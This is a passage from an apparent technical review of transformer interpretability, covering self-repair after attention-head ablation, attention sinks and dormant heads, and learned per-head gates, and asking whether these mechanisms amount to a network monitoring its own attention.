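Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair outside such narrow tasks. They removed single heads from models including GPT-2 Small and Medium, Llama-7B and several Pythia models, using up to a million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. For each head, they usually focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair partly offset the loss of many heads in later layers, but removing them still did some damage on average.

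The amount of repair varied widely, even for one head. On some tokens, later components made up for almost none of the loss. On others they overcorrected, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect was a poor predictor of how much their removal would change the output. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. This variability would be surprising if the network reliably detected missing heads, but a crude detector could produce it.

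One source of repair is the final normalisation step, usually LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the length of the vector. Heads often write in similar directions, so removing one tends to shorten the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, the effect on a logit is

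change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

If S/S′ is 1.02 and the right word's logit was 10 above a rival's, the first term widens the gap by 0.2. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda treat a direct effect above 1 as often significant. For one Pythia head, they found that S/S′ exceeded 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

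On average across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough, because Rushing and Nanda counted values below 0% as 0% and those above 100% as 100%. The mechanism is clearest in the last layer of Pythia models, where the heads and the feed-forward network run in parallel. Only the normalisation comes after these heads, yet they still observed repair. Dividing a vector by its length can't indicate whether a head is missing or which one it is.

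A second source of repair is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the selected cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The researchers picked the top neurons after measuring how much each one changed, which makes a few neurons look more important than they are. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and partly cancelled out. The top neurons also differed between texts. For one Pythia head, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens, so that head had no dedicated repair neuron.

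A more general kind of cancellation has the same effect. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly oppose each other, and *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces this to the feed-forward layers, which shrink whatever is in the residual stream. If later layers remove 30% of everything, a head that writes 2.0 has a net effect of only 1.4. Removing the head therefore takes away only 1.4, and the other 0.6 counts as self-repair by definition.

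### A switch or a fixed response?

McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a simple function. The text determines a value u, and one component writes u unless an experimenter changes its output to some other value x. A second component adds nothing if the output is u and adds u otherwise. The second component therefore has to check whether the first wrote what it should have, which is the monitoring reading of self-repair.

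If subtraction replaces the check, the second component always adds u − x. It still adds nothing in the intact network, where x equals u, and still adds u when x is zero. The two rules differ only at other values of x. If u is 2 and x is 1, the switch adds 2 and makes the total 3, while subtraction adds 1 and keeps the total at 2. An experiment that compares only an intact network with one where the first component's output is zero can't distinguish the two rules.

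Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore tested intermediate values. In GPT-2 Small, they paired each prompt for the name task with a version in which the two names were exchanged. They then set the outputs of two name movers to values between those on the two prompts. The position on this scale is λ, which is 1 for the original output, 0 for the midpoint, where the output favours neither name, and −1 for the output on the exchanged prompt. If a later head responds in fixed proportion, its contribution to the right answer should be

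contribution = a + γλ

where a and γ are constants for that head. A head that switches on when the signal is lost should instead stay level and then jump.

Seven of the ten heads in the last two layers followed a straight line with a negative γ, so they contributed more as the name movers' signal fell. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Of the other three heads, two hardly responded, and negative head 11.10 had a curved response. That curve became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled 10.7, since 11.10 receives much of the name movers' signal through it. The lines were fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1, and they predicted the heads' contributions at ½ and −½ well. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the response is smooth but not that it is exactly linear, because ½ and −½ lie between the fitted values.

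The same pattern appeared in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. Of 81 later components whose weights favoured or opposed words such as "true" and "false", 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were negative. The proportion might differ for components chosen another way.

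Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. This describes copy suppression well but is misleading for backup heads. A head with a negative slope helps more when the name movers help less, but it need not ever oppose the right answer. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured already favored the right answer, "Mary", before anyone removed the name movers.

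### What would count as noticing?

The straight lines are strong evidence against a sharp switch, but they don't rule out monitoring. The quantity u − x can itself be a comparison between what a component should have written and what it did write. Whether that is monitoring depends on whether u represents the expected output of a particular head or just the answer that fits the text.

Later components receive only the residual stream, so they can detect a removed head only through what is missing from the stream. If a researcher restored the head's exact output from another source, later components would behave as if the head were still there. To recognize the removal as a removal, the network would need some expectation of what the head would have written.

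A researcher could test for this expectation by comparing a removed name mover with one that wrote little for an ordinary reason, such as attending elsewhere. If the prediction of "Mary" is equally strong in both cases, backup heads that respond only to the prediction should behave the same way in both. A stronger response to the removal would suggest an expectation about the name mover itself, provided the rest of the stream was also similar.

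Another test is to remove the name movers and put back only the part of their output that raises the logit of "Mary". If the backup heads then behaved normally, they would need no information about the missing heads beyond the word those heads predicted. If they still behaved differently, the result would be harder to interpret, because the rest of a name mover's output may contain other information about the text. None of these studies ran either test.

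Gong and colleagues ruled out a response to damage in general. They found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal hurt the name task and disturbed the model's output about as much as removing the name movers did. The resulting changes in each head's importance did not identify the backup heads. This specificity is compatible with monitoring, but it would also be expected if the backup heads respond to the name movers' output with fixed weights. LayerNorm can't explain the specificity, since the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the researchers froze the normalisation.

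Training also gives little reason to expect a detector. The Chinchilla model never had to work with a missing head during training, so a state that indicated missing heads would not have been useful. In Dretske's terms, the state could not have acquired that function. However, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can cope without it.

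### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss a third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines the partial answer held in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to copy "Mary", and once one has done so, later heads copy it less. If an experimenter removes that first head, the name is still missing from the residual stream, so a later head adds it. The later head responds to the incomplete answer and needs no information about which head was removed.

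This account is compatible with fixed weights, but it goes further than the passive reading. If it is right, later heads can do the same job, and something in the stream indicates whether the job is done. Rushing and Nanda found some support for both predictions. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. They also found "self-repressing" heads, such as head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium. When they added this head's output to the stream before the head ran, its direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added more.

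Studies of other transformers fit the hypothesis in part. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a layer often lowered performance, which then recovered in later layers. But one model, TabPFN 2.5, usually failed to recover from changes to its early layers, which suggests that some early processing has to happen before there is a draft prediction to improve.

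There is also evidence against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that other heads don't compensate for missing previous-token and induction heads. The name task depends on a chain of specialised heads, which is hard to describe as repeated improvement of one guess. The hypothesis also doesn't explain repair by LayerNorm, which would occur even if no later head could do the missing head's job.

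### Self-repair and the five criteria

Self-repair meets the control criterion in some cases. Removing the name movers changes where the backup heads attend, and the effect seems to run through the backup heads' queries. Ahmad and colleagues calculated from the weights how well each later head could read the name movers' output. The match between that output and a head's query matrix strongly predicted the size of the head's response, with a rank correlation of 0.82, while the matches with its key and value matrices did not. The sample was only ten heads, but query composition would produce this pattern. Repair by the final LayerNorm or by neurons in the last feed-forward layer doesn't change attention, so it doesn't meet the criterion.

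Backup heads show no sign of meeting the target criterion. As with copy suppression, a backup head could respond to the prediction of "Mary", or its absence, without any information about where the name movers had attended. The signal may well be compact, but so far it appears to carry information about whether the answer has been predicted rather than about attention.

The prediction criterion requires the network to predict what a head will attend to. Such a prediction could explain how a later component detects that a head has failed, but nobody has found one. The backup heads' response depends on what is in the residual stream when they run, and fixed weights are enough to produce it.

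The self-repressing heads come closest to meeting the error criterion. When Rushing and Nanda added head 21.1's output to the stream in advance, the head contributed less. The signal it responded to was false if it meant "this head has already attended", but would have been correct if it meant "this part of the answer is done", because the added output had already changed the model's prediction.

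## Do attention sinks let a head regulate itself?

Head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium writes less when its output is already in the residual stream. Many heads in large language models write almost nothing at many positions, because they give nearly all their attention weight to an attention sink, a token whose value vector is close to zero. The sink is usually the first token in the text. The same head may attend to the sink at one word and to something relevant at the next, so it seems to switch itself on and off. This would be a simple case of self-regulation if the switching depended on information about the head's own attention.

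### Attending to nothing

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must distribute all of its weight even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head gives each token in "The dog slept" a score of 0, and the tokens have the values (4, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) as before. Each token gets a third of the weight, so the head outputs (1.67, 1.00) even though no token matched its query.

Now we add a sink token at the start, with a score of 5 and a value of zero. The exponential of 5 is 148.4 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the sink gets 148.4/151.4, or 98% of the weight. The result shrinks to (0.03, 0.02). If the score of "dog" then rises to 8, "dog" gets 95% of the weight, the sink gets 5%, and the result is (0.00, 1.90).

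A sink with a value of exactly zero therefore works like a volume control. If Z is the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens and s₀ is the sink's score, the head's result is what it would have been without the sink, multiplied by

g = Z / (Z + e^s₀)

In the example, g is 0.02 when nothing matches and 0.95 when "dog" does. A head can lower g by matching the sink's key more strongly or by matching all the other keys more weakly. When the current token is new, an induction head's g is probably low for the second reason, because no earlier position matches its query.

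### Why the first token?

Sinks are common in current models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token at least 80% of their attention weight on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Many models begin every text with a special start token, but other tokens can also become sinks if they come first.

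*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traces how this happens in the Llama and Qwen models. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers process it in the same way in every text. An early feed-forward layer then adds very large numbers, called massive activations, to a few dimensions of its vector. They stay in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them. Before each attention layer, the model normalises the vector by dividing it by its length, which is mostly determined by these few large entries. The other entries shrink to almost nothing, so the normalised vector is nearly the same whatever the token was. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position.

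The sink's key is therefore almost constant, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes it as a bias. The paper also reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector in the residual stream is much longer than the others, but its keys and values are much shorter. The sink still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

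Massive activations help create attention sinks but aren't necessary for them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. Normalising each layer's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

GPT-2 builds its sink in a slightly different way. Its queries include a learned constant, the query bias, which adds an amount to each position's score that is the same for every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this amount is exceptionally large for the first position. The reason is that the first feed-forward layer turns the vector for "position 1" into a signal with massive activations, and the key matrix converts this signal into a key that lines up with the query bias. They tested the account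 on 300 texts by changing one component at a time and measuring the average weight on the first position:

| Intervention | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Exchange the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Exchange their unprocessed position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
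| Remove the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Remove three random columns | 0.563 |

The sink in GPT-2 thus depends on the processed position signal and hardly at all on which token comes first. Other models form sinks without a query bias or without position vectors of this kind, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that more than one circuit can produce a sink.

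### Heads that work on some inputs and rest on others

A head that always attended to the sink would be useless. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, propose that many heads are active on some inputs and dormant on others. They demonstrated this with an artificial language of 64 characters, in a task they call Bigram-Backcopy. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. But after the trigger characters "t", "e" and the space, the next character repeats the character before the trigger. For example, "at" is always followed by another "a".

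The researchers trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on this task. The feed-forward network learned the ordinary probabilities, and the head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, whose value vector was the smallest in the text. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not harm the other predictions.

Guo and colleagues explain the sink by a feedback loop in training. After an ordinary character, anything the head copies makes the prediction worse. Training therefore shifts weight to whichever token does the least harm. Once the start token has most of the weight, its value matters more than any other, and training shrinks that value further, which makes the start token an even better place for the weight. In a simplified model with a small, constant value at the start token, the sink's score grows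 as

½ log t

where t is the training time. The exponential of the score, which determines the weight, then doubles each time t quadruples. The loop depends on softmax. When the researchers used ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, the model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps and formed no sink.

Something similar happens in real models. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on prose from Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues found a much narrower trigger in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Among the value vectors they compared, the apostrophe's was the largest and the start token's was the smallest.

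### How many heads are dormant?

A high attention weight on the first token is not a reliable sign that a head is dormant. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of scoring heads, using attention weights, the lengths of value vectors, or the lengths of the heads' outputs. For each prompt in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero. They measured how many heads they could remove before accuracy differed by more than 1% from the intact model's.

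Averaged over 14 models, 4.61% of heads could be removed when heads were chosen by their weight on the first token, and 12.18% when they were chosen by the best of the other scores for each model. The second figure is a little generous because the best score was picked after the fact. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output compared with other heads in its layer, which came first for eight models. The gap between first-token weight and the best alternative was largest in the OLMo 2 family. In one of these models, only 1.5% of heads could be removed using first-token weight, compared with 19.5% using the best alternative.

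Even 12% is far below the share of heads with strong sinks. In Llama 3.1 8B, Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in 46% of heads, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 8.6% of heads when they chose them by first-token weight, or 17.1% with the best score. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap makes sense if many heads do little at most positions but something important at a few, because removing a head for a whole prompt also removes those few contributions.

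High weight on a sink doesn't even prove that a head is resting. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from "broadcast" sinks, whose values are as long as those of other tokens. A head that attends to a broadcast sink from every position adds nearly the same vector everywhere. To show the difference, they derived a limit on the value of a sink that really does nothing. If a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its weight, its output is no longer than δ, and no value is longer than V, then the sink's value is no longer than

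(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For example, if the sink receives 98% of the weight, the output is at most 0.1, and the values are at most 4, then the limit is 0.18.

Both kinds of sink occur in DINOv2, an image transformer. Do-nothing sinks have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length and cluster in the early and middle layers, while broadcast sinks cluster in the deeper ones. Giving a do-nothing sink an ordinary value vector disrupted the model's representations of the image, but setting the vector to zero had little effect. Image transformers have no causal mask, so the proportions of the two kinds may be quite different in language models.

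### Does softmax need a sink?

Guo and colleagues' feedback loop shows how training can produce a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for one kind of task, a network can't learn to stay inactive without one. Each sequence contains a start token, one trigger and several ordinary tokens with random content. The model has to output the average of all the tokens so far, except the start token, at the trigger and zero at every other position.

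The proof relies on the fact that a token's value is the same whichever position attends to it. If the head gives 30% of its weight to an ordinary token when it should output zero, that token's value must be close to zero. But at the trigger, the same value must later carry the token's content into the average, so it can't be close to zero. Ran-Milo reduces the problem to short sequences to exclude solutions in which several values cancel. The start token has no content to pass on, so its value can be zero. In a model with one layer, the weight on the start token must therefore approach 1 at every position except the trigger as the model's worst error approaches zero. With several layers, the proof shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions. ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the start token, because its weights can all be zero.

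Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on a related task, conditional damping. Each token is a random vector, which the head has to reproduce unless the vector points partly along a fixed direction, in which case the head should output zero. In every run they tested, the head used a sink with a value near zero, though it could have attended to many tokens and let their values cancel. Its query and key matrices also came to amplify one direction far more than any other. This is consistent with a single feature of the current token determining whether the head attends to the sink.

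These results might suggest that a good language model has to have many sinks, but Sun and colleagues found ways to remove most of them. One was to add gates that can turn a head down directly, which left sinks in only 4.5–6.4% of heads, compared with 46.0% in the standard model. Another was to change which positions counted during training. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

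| Positions that counted | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

When early positions didn't count, most sinks disappeared, and in three of the four cases the model predicted text about as well as before. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby words. Such a head can ignore distant text by putting its spare weight on the first token.

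The proof and these experiments are compatible. The proof applies only if a head's weights must add up to some minimum amount and the head has no other way to output zero. A gate provides another way, so Ran-Milo explicitly excludes gated attention from the claim. The models in the table have no gates, so their results need a different explanation. The proof also assumes that the task requires an output of almost exactly zero at some positions and detailed content at others. Training on long texts alone may give heads less reason to produce such outputs, or small nonzero outputs may not disrupt later layers. In any case, a model with several layers can satisfy the theorem with a single sink in one layer, and at least 1.2% of the heads in each of these models had a sink.

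### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks benefit the whole network by limiting how much attention layers mix information between tokens. If many layers in a row take broad averages, the vectors at different positions become more and more alike, and the network loses the distinctions it needs. The weight that goes to a sink doesn't add to this mixing.

To make this precise, they ask how much a small change to token i at the bottom of the network can alter the vector at position j at the top. The change can travel along many paths, moving from one position to another at each layer or staying where it is. Leaving aside a constant that depends on the network, the effect is at most

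Σ (product of the weights along the path)

where the sum runs over all paths from i to j, and each weight combines all the heads in a layer and allows for the residual stream. Suppose a path crosses three layers and each layer passes on 0.5 of a change. The path then contributes 0.125. If sinks cut each weight to 0.1, it contributes 0.001.

Barbero and colleagues expect more sinks in larger models, which have more layers and heads, and in longer texts, which have more paths. The Llama 3.1 figures fit this prediction. The researchers also trained small models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many more at greater lengths. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network without the start token.

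This last experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the start token can damage a model in other ways. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start token always in first place and then removed it, the sinks vanished but the average loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that predicts so badly may spread changes widely for reasons unrelated to mixing. If Gemma depends on its start token in the same way, the experiment compared a working model with a broken one. The trend with model size could also arise because larger models may have more specialised heads, which are less useful on any given text.

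The results of Sun and colleagues are a more serious problem for the over-mixing account. If sinks exist to limit mixing in long texts, training only on late positions should make them more common, but it made them much rarer. Sun and colleagues also found about as many sinks with a maximum length of 256 tokens as with 4,096. This may differ from Barbero and colleagues' result because Sun and colleagues trained much larger models, or because the effect of length levels off before 256 tokens. The account could still be right that sinks reduce mixing, because a head that attends mostly to a sink takes in less from other tokens. But the evidence conflicts on whether sinks form for that reason.

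Even if the account is right, the network may not monitor how much mixing has taken place. Heads could learn to put most of their weight on the sink often because this worked well on average in training. If the network did regulate mixing, more heads in later layers would do this when earlier layers had mixed more than usual. A researcher could test this by making some early heads spread their weight more widely and checking whether later heads moved more weight to the sink, while controlling for the change in the early heads' outputs.

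### Does a resting head represent its own attention?

In all these examples, the head's query determines from the current input whether the head rests. The sink can't contain any information about this because its key is fixed before the model reads the rest of the text. Any information about the head's attention would have to be in the query or the other keys, but researchers have found only information about the text there: an apostrophe, a trigger character or a direction in the current token's vector. On this evidence, the sink mechanism fails the target criterion.

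The volume g is a better candidate than the query. It depends on Z, a single number summarizing how well anything in the text matches the query, so it easily meets the compactness criterion. But g is the share of the head's attention weight that doesn't go to the sink, and heads don't pass on their weights. When g is small, later layers receive only a weak output, which could also mean that the head attended to ordinary tokens whose values were small or cancelled out.

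The mechanism also fails the prediction criterion. Guo and colleagues expect a head to become dormant where the model predicts well without it and where its usual output would do harm. The comparison between active and dormant behaviour happens during training, over many examples, so the trained head only has to detect the kind of input on which dormancy helped. It couldn't check its output before setting its attention weights, because those weights, like any head's, don't depend on the value vectors.

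An earlier component could instead forecast what the head will do, and change the head's query if its output would be harmful. Guo and colleagues mention a proposal by Gurnee and colleagues that some neurons deactivate attention heads. Such neurons would be a good place to look for a forecast, though a neuron could also deactivate a head in response to a feature of the text, without forecasting what the head will do.

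The mechanism meets only one other criterion, control. Changing the feature that a head's query responds to changes whether the head rests, and in GPT-2, swapping the processed signals of the first two positions removes nearly all the weight from the first position. This control follows a fixed rule, just as cold skin triggers extra heat in Conant and Ashby's cow.

A dormant head can make mistakes about the text. If the apostrophe head in Gemma failed to detect an unusual apostrophe, it would rest when it should have copied something. To meet the error criterion, however, some state would have to indicate that the head was resting while it was attending to a word, or the reverse. Like a query, the volume g can't be wrong in this way, and no one has found a separate state that tracks whether the head is resting.

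## What does a learned gate on a head respond to?

A head can switch off indirectly by putting nearly all its attention weight on an attention sink, a token whose value is close to zero. Several recent language models have more direct controls. Some multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. Others add a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head's weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. The gate is the more interesting candidate for a model of attention, because the network computes it without using the head's attention pattern. To open only when the head was about to find something useful, the gate would have to depend on some prediction of what the head would find.

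### A gate and a sink parameter

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, trace these gates to *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper that aimed to make models easier to run at low numerical precision. In the simplest version, the head's result becomes

σ(w·x) × Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where x is the normalised residual stream at the current position, w is a learned vector for that head, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The function σ turns −4 into 0.02, 0 into 0.5 and 4 into 0.98. A finer version has a separate gate for every entry of the head's result, so it can let part of the result through.

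The learned constant, or sink parameter, acts like the score of a token that has no value vector. If b is the constant and Z is again the sum of the exponentials of the real tokens' scores, the weights on real tokens sum to

Z / (Z + e^b) = σ(log Z − b)

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the formula for how an ordinary attention sink scales a head's output to show that it resembles a gate.

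A sink parameter makes the head's volume depend on whether anything matched the query, as the sink did in the earlier "The dog slept" example, but the gate's formula doesn't contain Z. In the first layer, x usually depends only on the current token and perhaps its position, so the gate at "slept" has the same value whether or not the text mentions a dog. In later layers, x also contains what earlier heads wrote at that position, which the gate can use.

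*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with one gate per head, describes such a gate as an "input-dependent sink token". The two are algebraically equivalent if the sink's score is log Z − w·x, where Z is the softmax denominator without the sink and w·x is the gate's value before the sigmoid. A better match between query and keys raises Z, but this also raises the sink's score, which exactly cancels the effect of the match on the gate.

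### Where the gate works best

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants in models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. In the larger models, the team tried gates after the queries, the keys, the values, each head's weighted average, and the attention layer's final output. Perplexity was 6.03 without a gate. It fell to 5.76 with a gate on each head's weighted average and to 5.82 with a gate on the values, but was 5.98 or above with a gate at any of the other three positions. Adding parameters elsewhere in the network lowered it to 5.95 at best.

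The gates also changed how much attention the first token received, averaged across layers:

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One per entry of each head's result | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| One per entry, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
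| One per entry, same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| One per entry, never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The last row suggests why gates replace sinks. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 can't silence a head, so the head still needs the sink. Heads that share a gate can't rest independently of one another. A gate on the values has a different limitation: it acts at the token the head looks at, so it has the same effect whichever position is looking. (Qiu and colleagues write that shared gates and value gates don't reduce the weight on the first token, but in their own figures it falls by about a third.)

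Better predictions don't show that a gate makes good decisions, because almost any nonlinear step between a head's linear value and output matrices makes the head more expressive. When Qiu and colleagues normalised each head's result and used no gate, perplexity still fell to 5.85. There is also evidence that removing sinks helps in some circumstances. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that gates reduced the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by only about 0.004 when training began from weights of the usual size, but by about 0.047 when it began from smaller weights, which produced stronger sinks.

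Gating helped most on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5. When the researchers extended the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the altered encoding, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

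The effect on sinks may not hold at every scale. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce it in models of about one million parameters, though they acknowledge that such small models are a weak guide to large ones.

### What the gate has access to

In the models of Qiu and colleagues, the gate takes as input the same normalised vector that the head uses to form its query. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose gates take as input the compressed vector that it uses to form its queries. In both designs the gate does not receive the head's keys, attention pattern or retrieved values, so the network could compute the gate before any attention scores.

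Sun and colleagues tested which inputs a gate needs. Gates that read the current residual stream removed most sinks, but strong sinks remained when the gate was a learned constant or depended only on the token's position or its original embedding. So the current word alone isn't enough for a gate to replace a sink, and the gate must use something that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. That could be a fact about the text, such as whether the word has occurred before, or information about what the head is likely to find. Su and colleagues note that researchers still understand little about how gates develop during training.

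### Do gates choose among heads?

Fu and colleagues compare attention layers to a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. On their reading, the heads are the experts and the gates are the router. An ordinary attention sink or a sink parameter provides an implicit gate, equal to one minus the attention weight on the sink.

Mixtures of experts often come to rely on a few experts and neglect the rest. Fu and colleagues looked for a similar "head collapse" by averaging each head's gate over many tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B (ordinary sinks), GPT-OSS-20B (sink parameters) and Qwen3-Next (explicit gates), some heads had high averages and many had very low ones. In models they trained themselves, this imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off. It grew fastest with explicit gates, perhaps because a model with ordinary sinks has to form the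 sink before it has anything that works as a gate.

They then penalised the imbalance during training, in proportion to the square of the standard deviation of the heads' average gates divided by their mean. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.15 to 1.40 percentage points in all nine comparisons, which covered three model sizes and the three kinds of attention. This suggests that the imbalance wastes some capacity.

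However, a low average gate doesn't prove that a head is idle. In a model with ordinary sinks, the measure depends entirely on first-token weight, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found doesn't reliably identify the heads a model can do without. The comparison with a router is also loose. The router in Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter models compares 128 experts for each token and selects eight, whereas a head's gate depends on its own w·x, so opening one gate doesn't close another. This arrangement doesn't require the network to represent what the other heads are doing.

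Without the penalty, Fu and colleagues found head collapse, with the same few heads dominating on every dataset they tried, so part of a gate's value seems to be a fixed setting for that head. The value can't be entirely fixed, because in Qiu and colleagues' experiment a gate with the same value for every input left 36.4% of the attention weight on the first token. Averages over a dataset also hide changes in a gate's value from one token to the next.

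### Sinks that remain beside gates

An explicit control doesn't always replace the implicit one. According to Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 has sink parameters, but its first token still receives substantial attention. They warn that the same could happen in gated models. If a gated head also gives a weight of a₀ to a token with a value of zero, its total volume is

σ(w·x) × (1 − a₀)

A researcher who measured only the explicit gate would then misjudge how active the head was. The second factor still depends on how well other tokens match the query, so a gated head can remain partly sensitive to those matches even though the gate is not.

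Gates can also encourage broadcast sinks, which don't turn a head down. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to an image transformer, the average number of broadcast sinks per image rose from 0.09 to 3.80, while do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 to zero. The number of broadcast sinks dropped to 0.53 when the researchers added a separate pathway for sharing information across the image and penalised the use of attention for that purpose.

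Gates are now common in released models, including Qwen3-Next, Step 3.5 Flash, Motif 3, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers use gated attention, and the others use a more efficient mechanism with a fixed-size memory. The model accepts up to a million tokens, but Rizwan and colleagues point out that its developers published only benchmark scores at that length, with no measurements of sinks.

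### Could a gate forecast whether its head will be useful?

A gate can predict something about what its head will find only if the residual stream at the current position contains information about it. For example, when a gated induction head processes the second "Ada" in a text that mentioned Ada Lovelace earlier, a duplicate-token head in an earlier layer may already have marked "Ada" as a repeat. A gate that responds to this feature will open when there is a match and stay nearly shut otherwise.

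One way to measure a gate's accuracy is to force it fully open and then fully shut at a single position, and compare the model's loss on the next token. The difference in loss measures how useful the head is there. If the gate's normal value correlates with this difference even among positions with the same current word, the gate is responding to more than that word.

That still wouldn't show that the gate predicts the head's attention. Training could produce the same correlation by closing the gate on kinds of text where the head usually does harm. The gate and the query are also computed from the same vector, so the gate may correlate with the head's attention pattern because both respond to the same feature.

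A researcher could also test whether a linear readout of the residual stream recovers log Z before the head runs, and whether the gate depends on the direction that carries it. This would show whether the stream contains a forecast of how well anything will match the query. Massive activations can make a linear readout harder to train, so comparisons with ungated models need care. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated and ungated models contained similar amounts of linearly readable information about the next token once the researchers put every dimension on the same scale.

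The best test would change what the head can find without changing the text. In the Ada Lovelace example, a researcher could remove the previous-token head's output at "Lovelace". "Ada" would still be a repeated word, but the induction head could no longer find its match. A gate that responds to repetition would stay open, while one that forecasts the head's attention should close, as long as another head has carried information about the change to the second "Ada" before the gate acts. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues ran a test like this.

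### How far a gate meets the criteria

A gate is compact, with one number per head, or 128 in the finer version that Qiu and colleagues used. It also acts early enough to predict its head's attention, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

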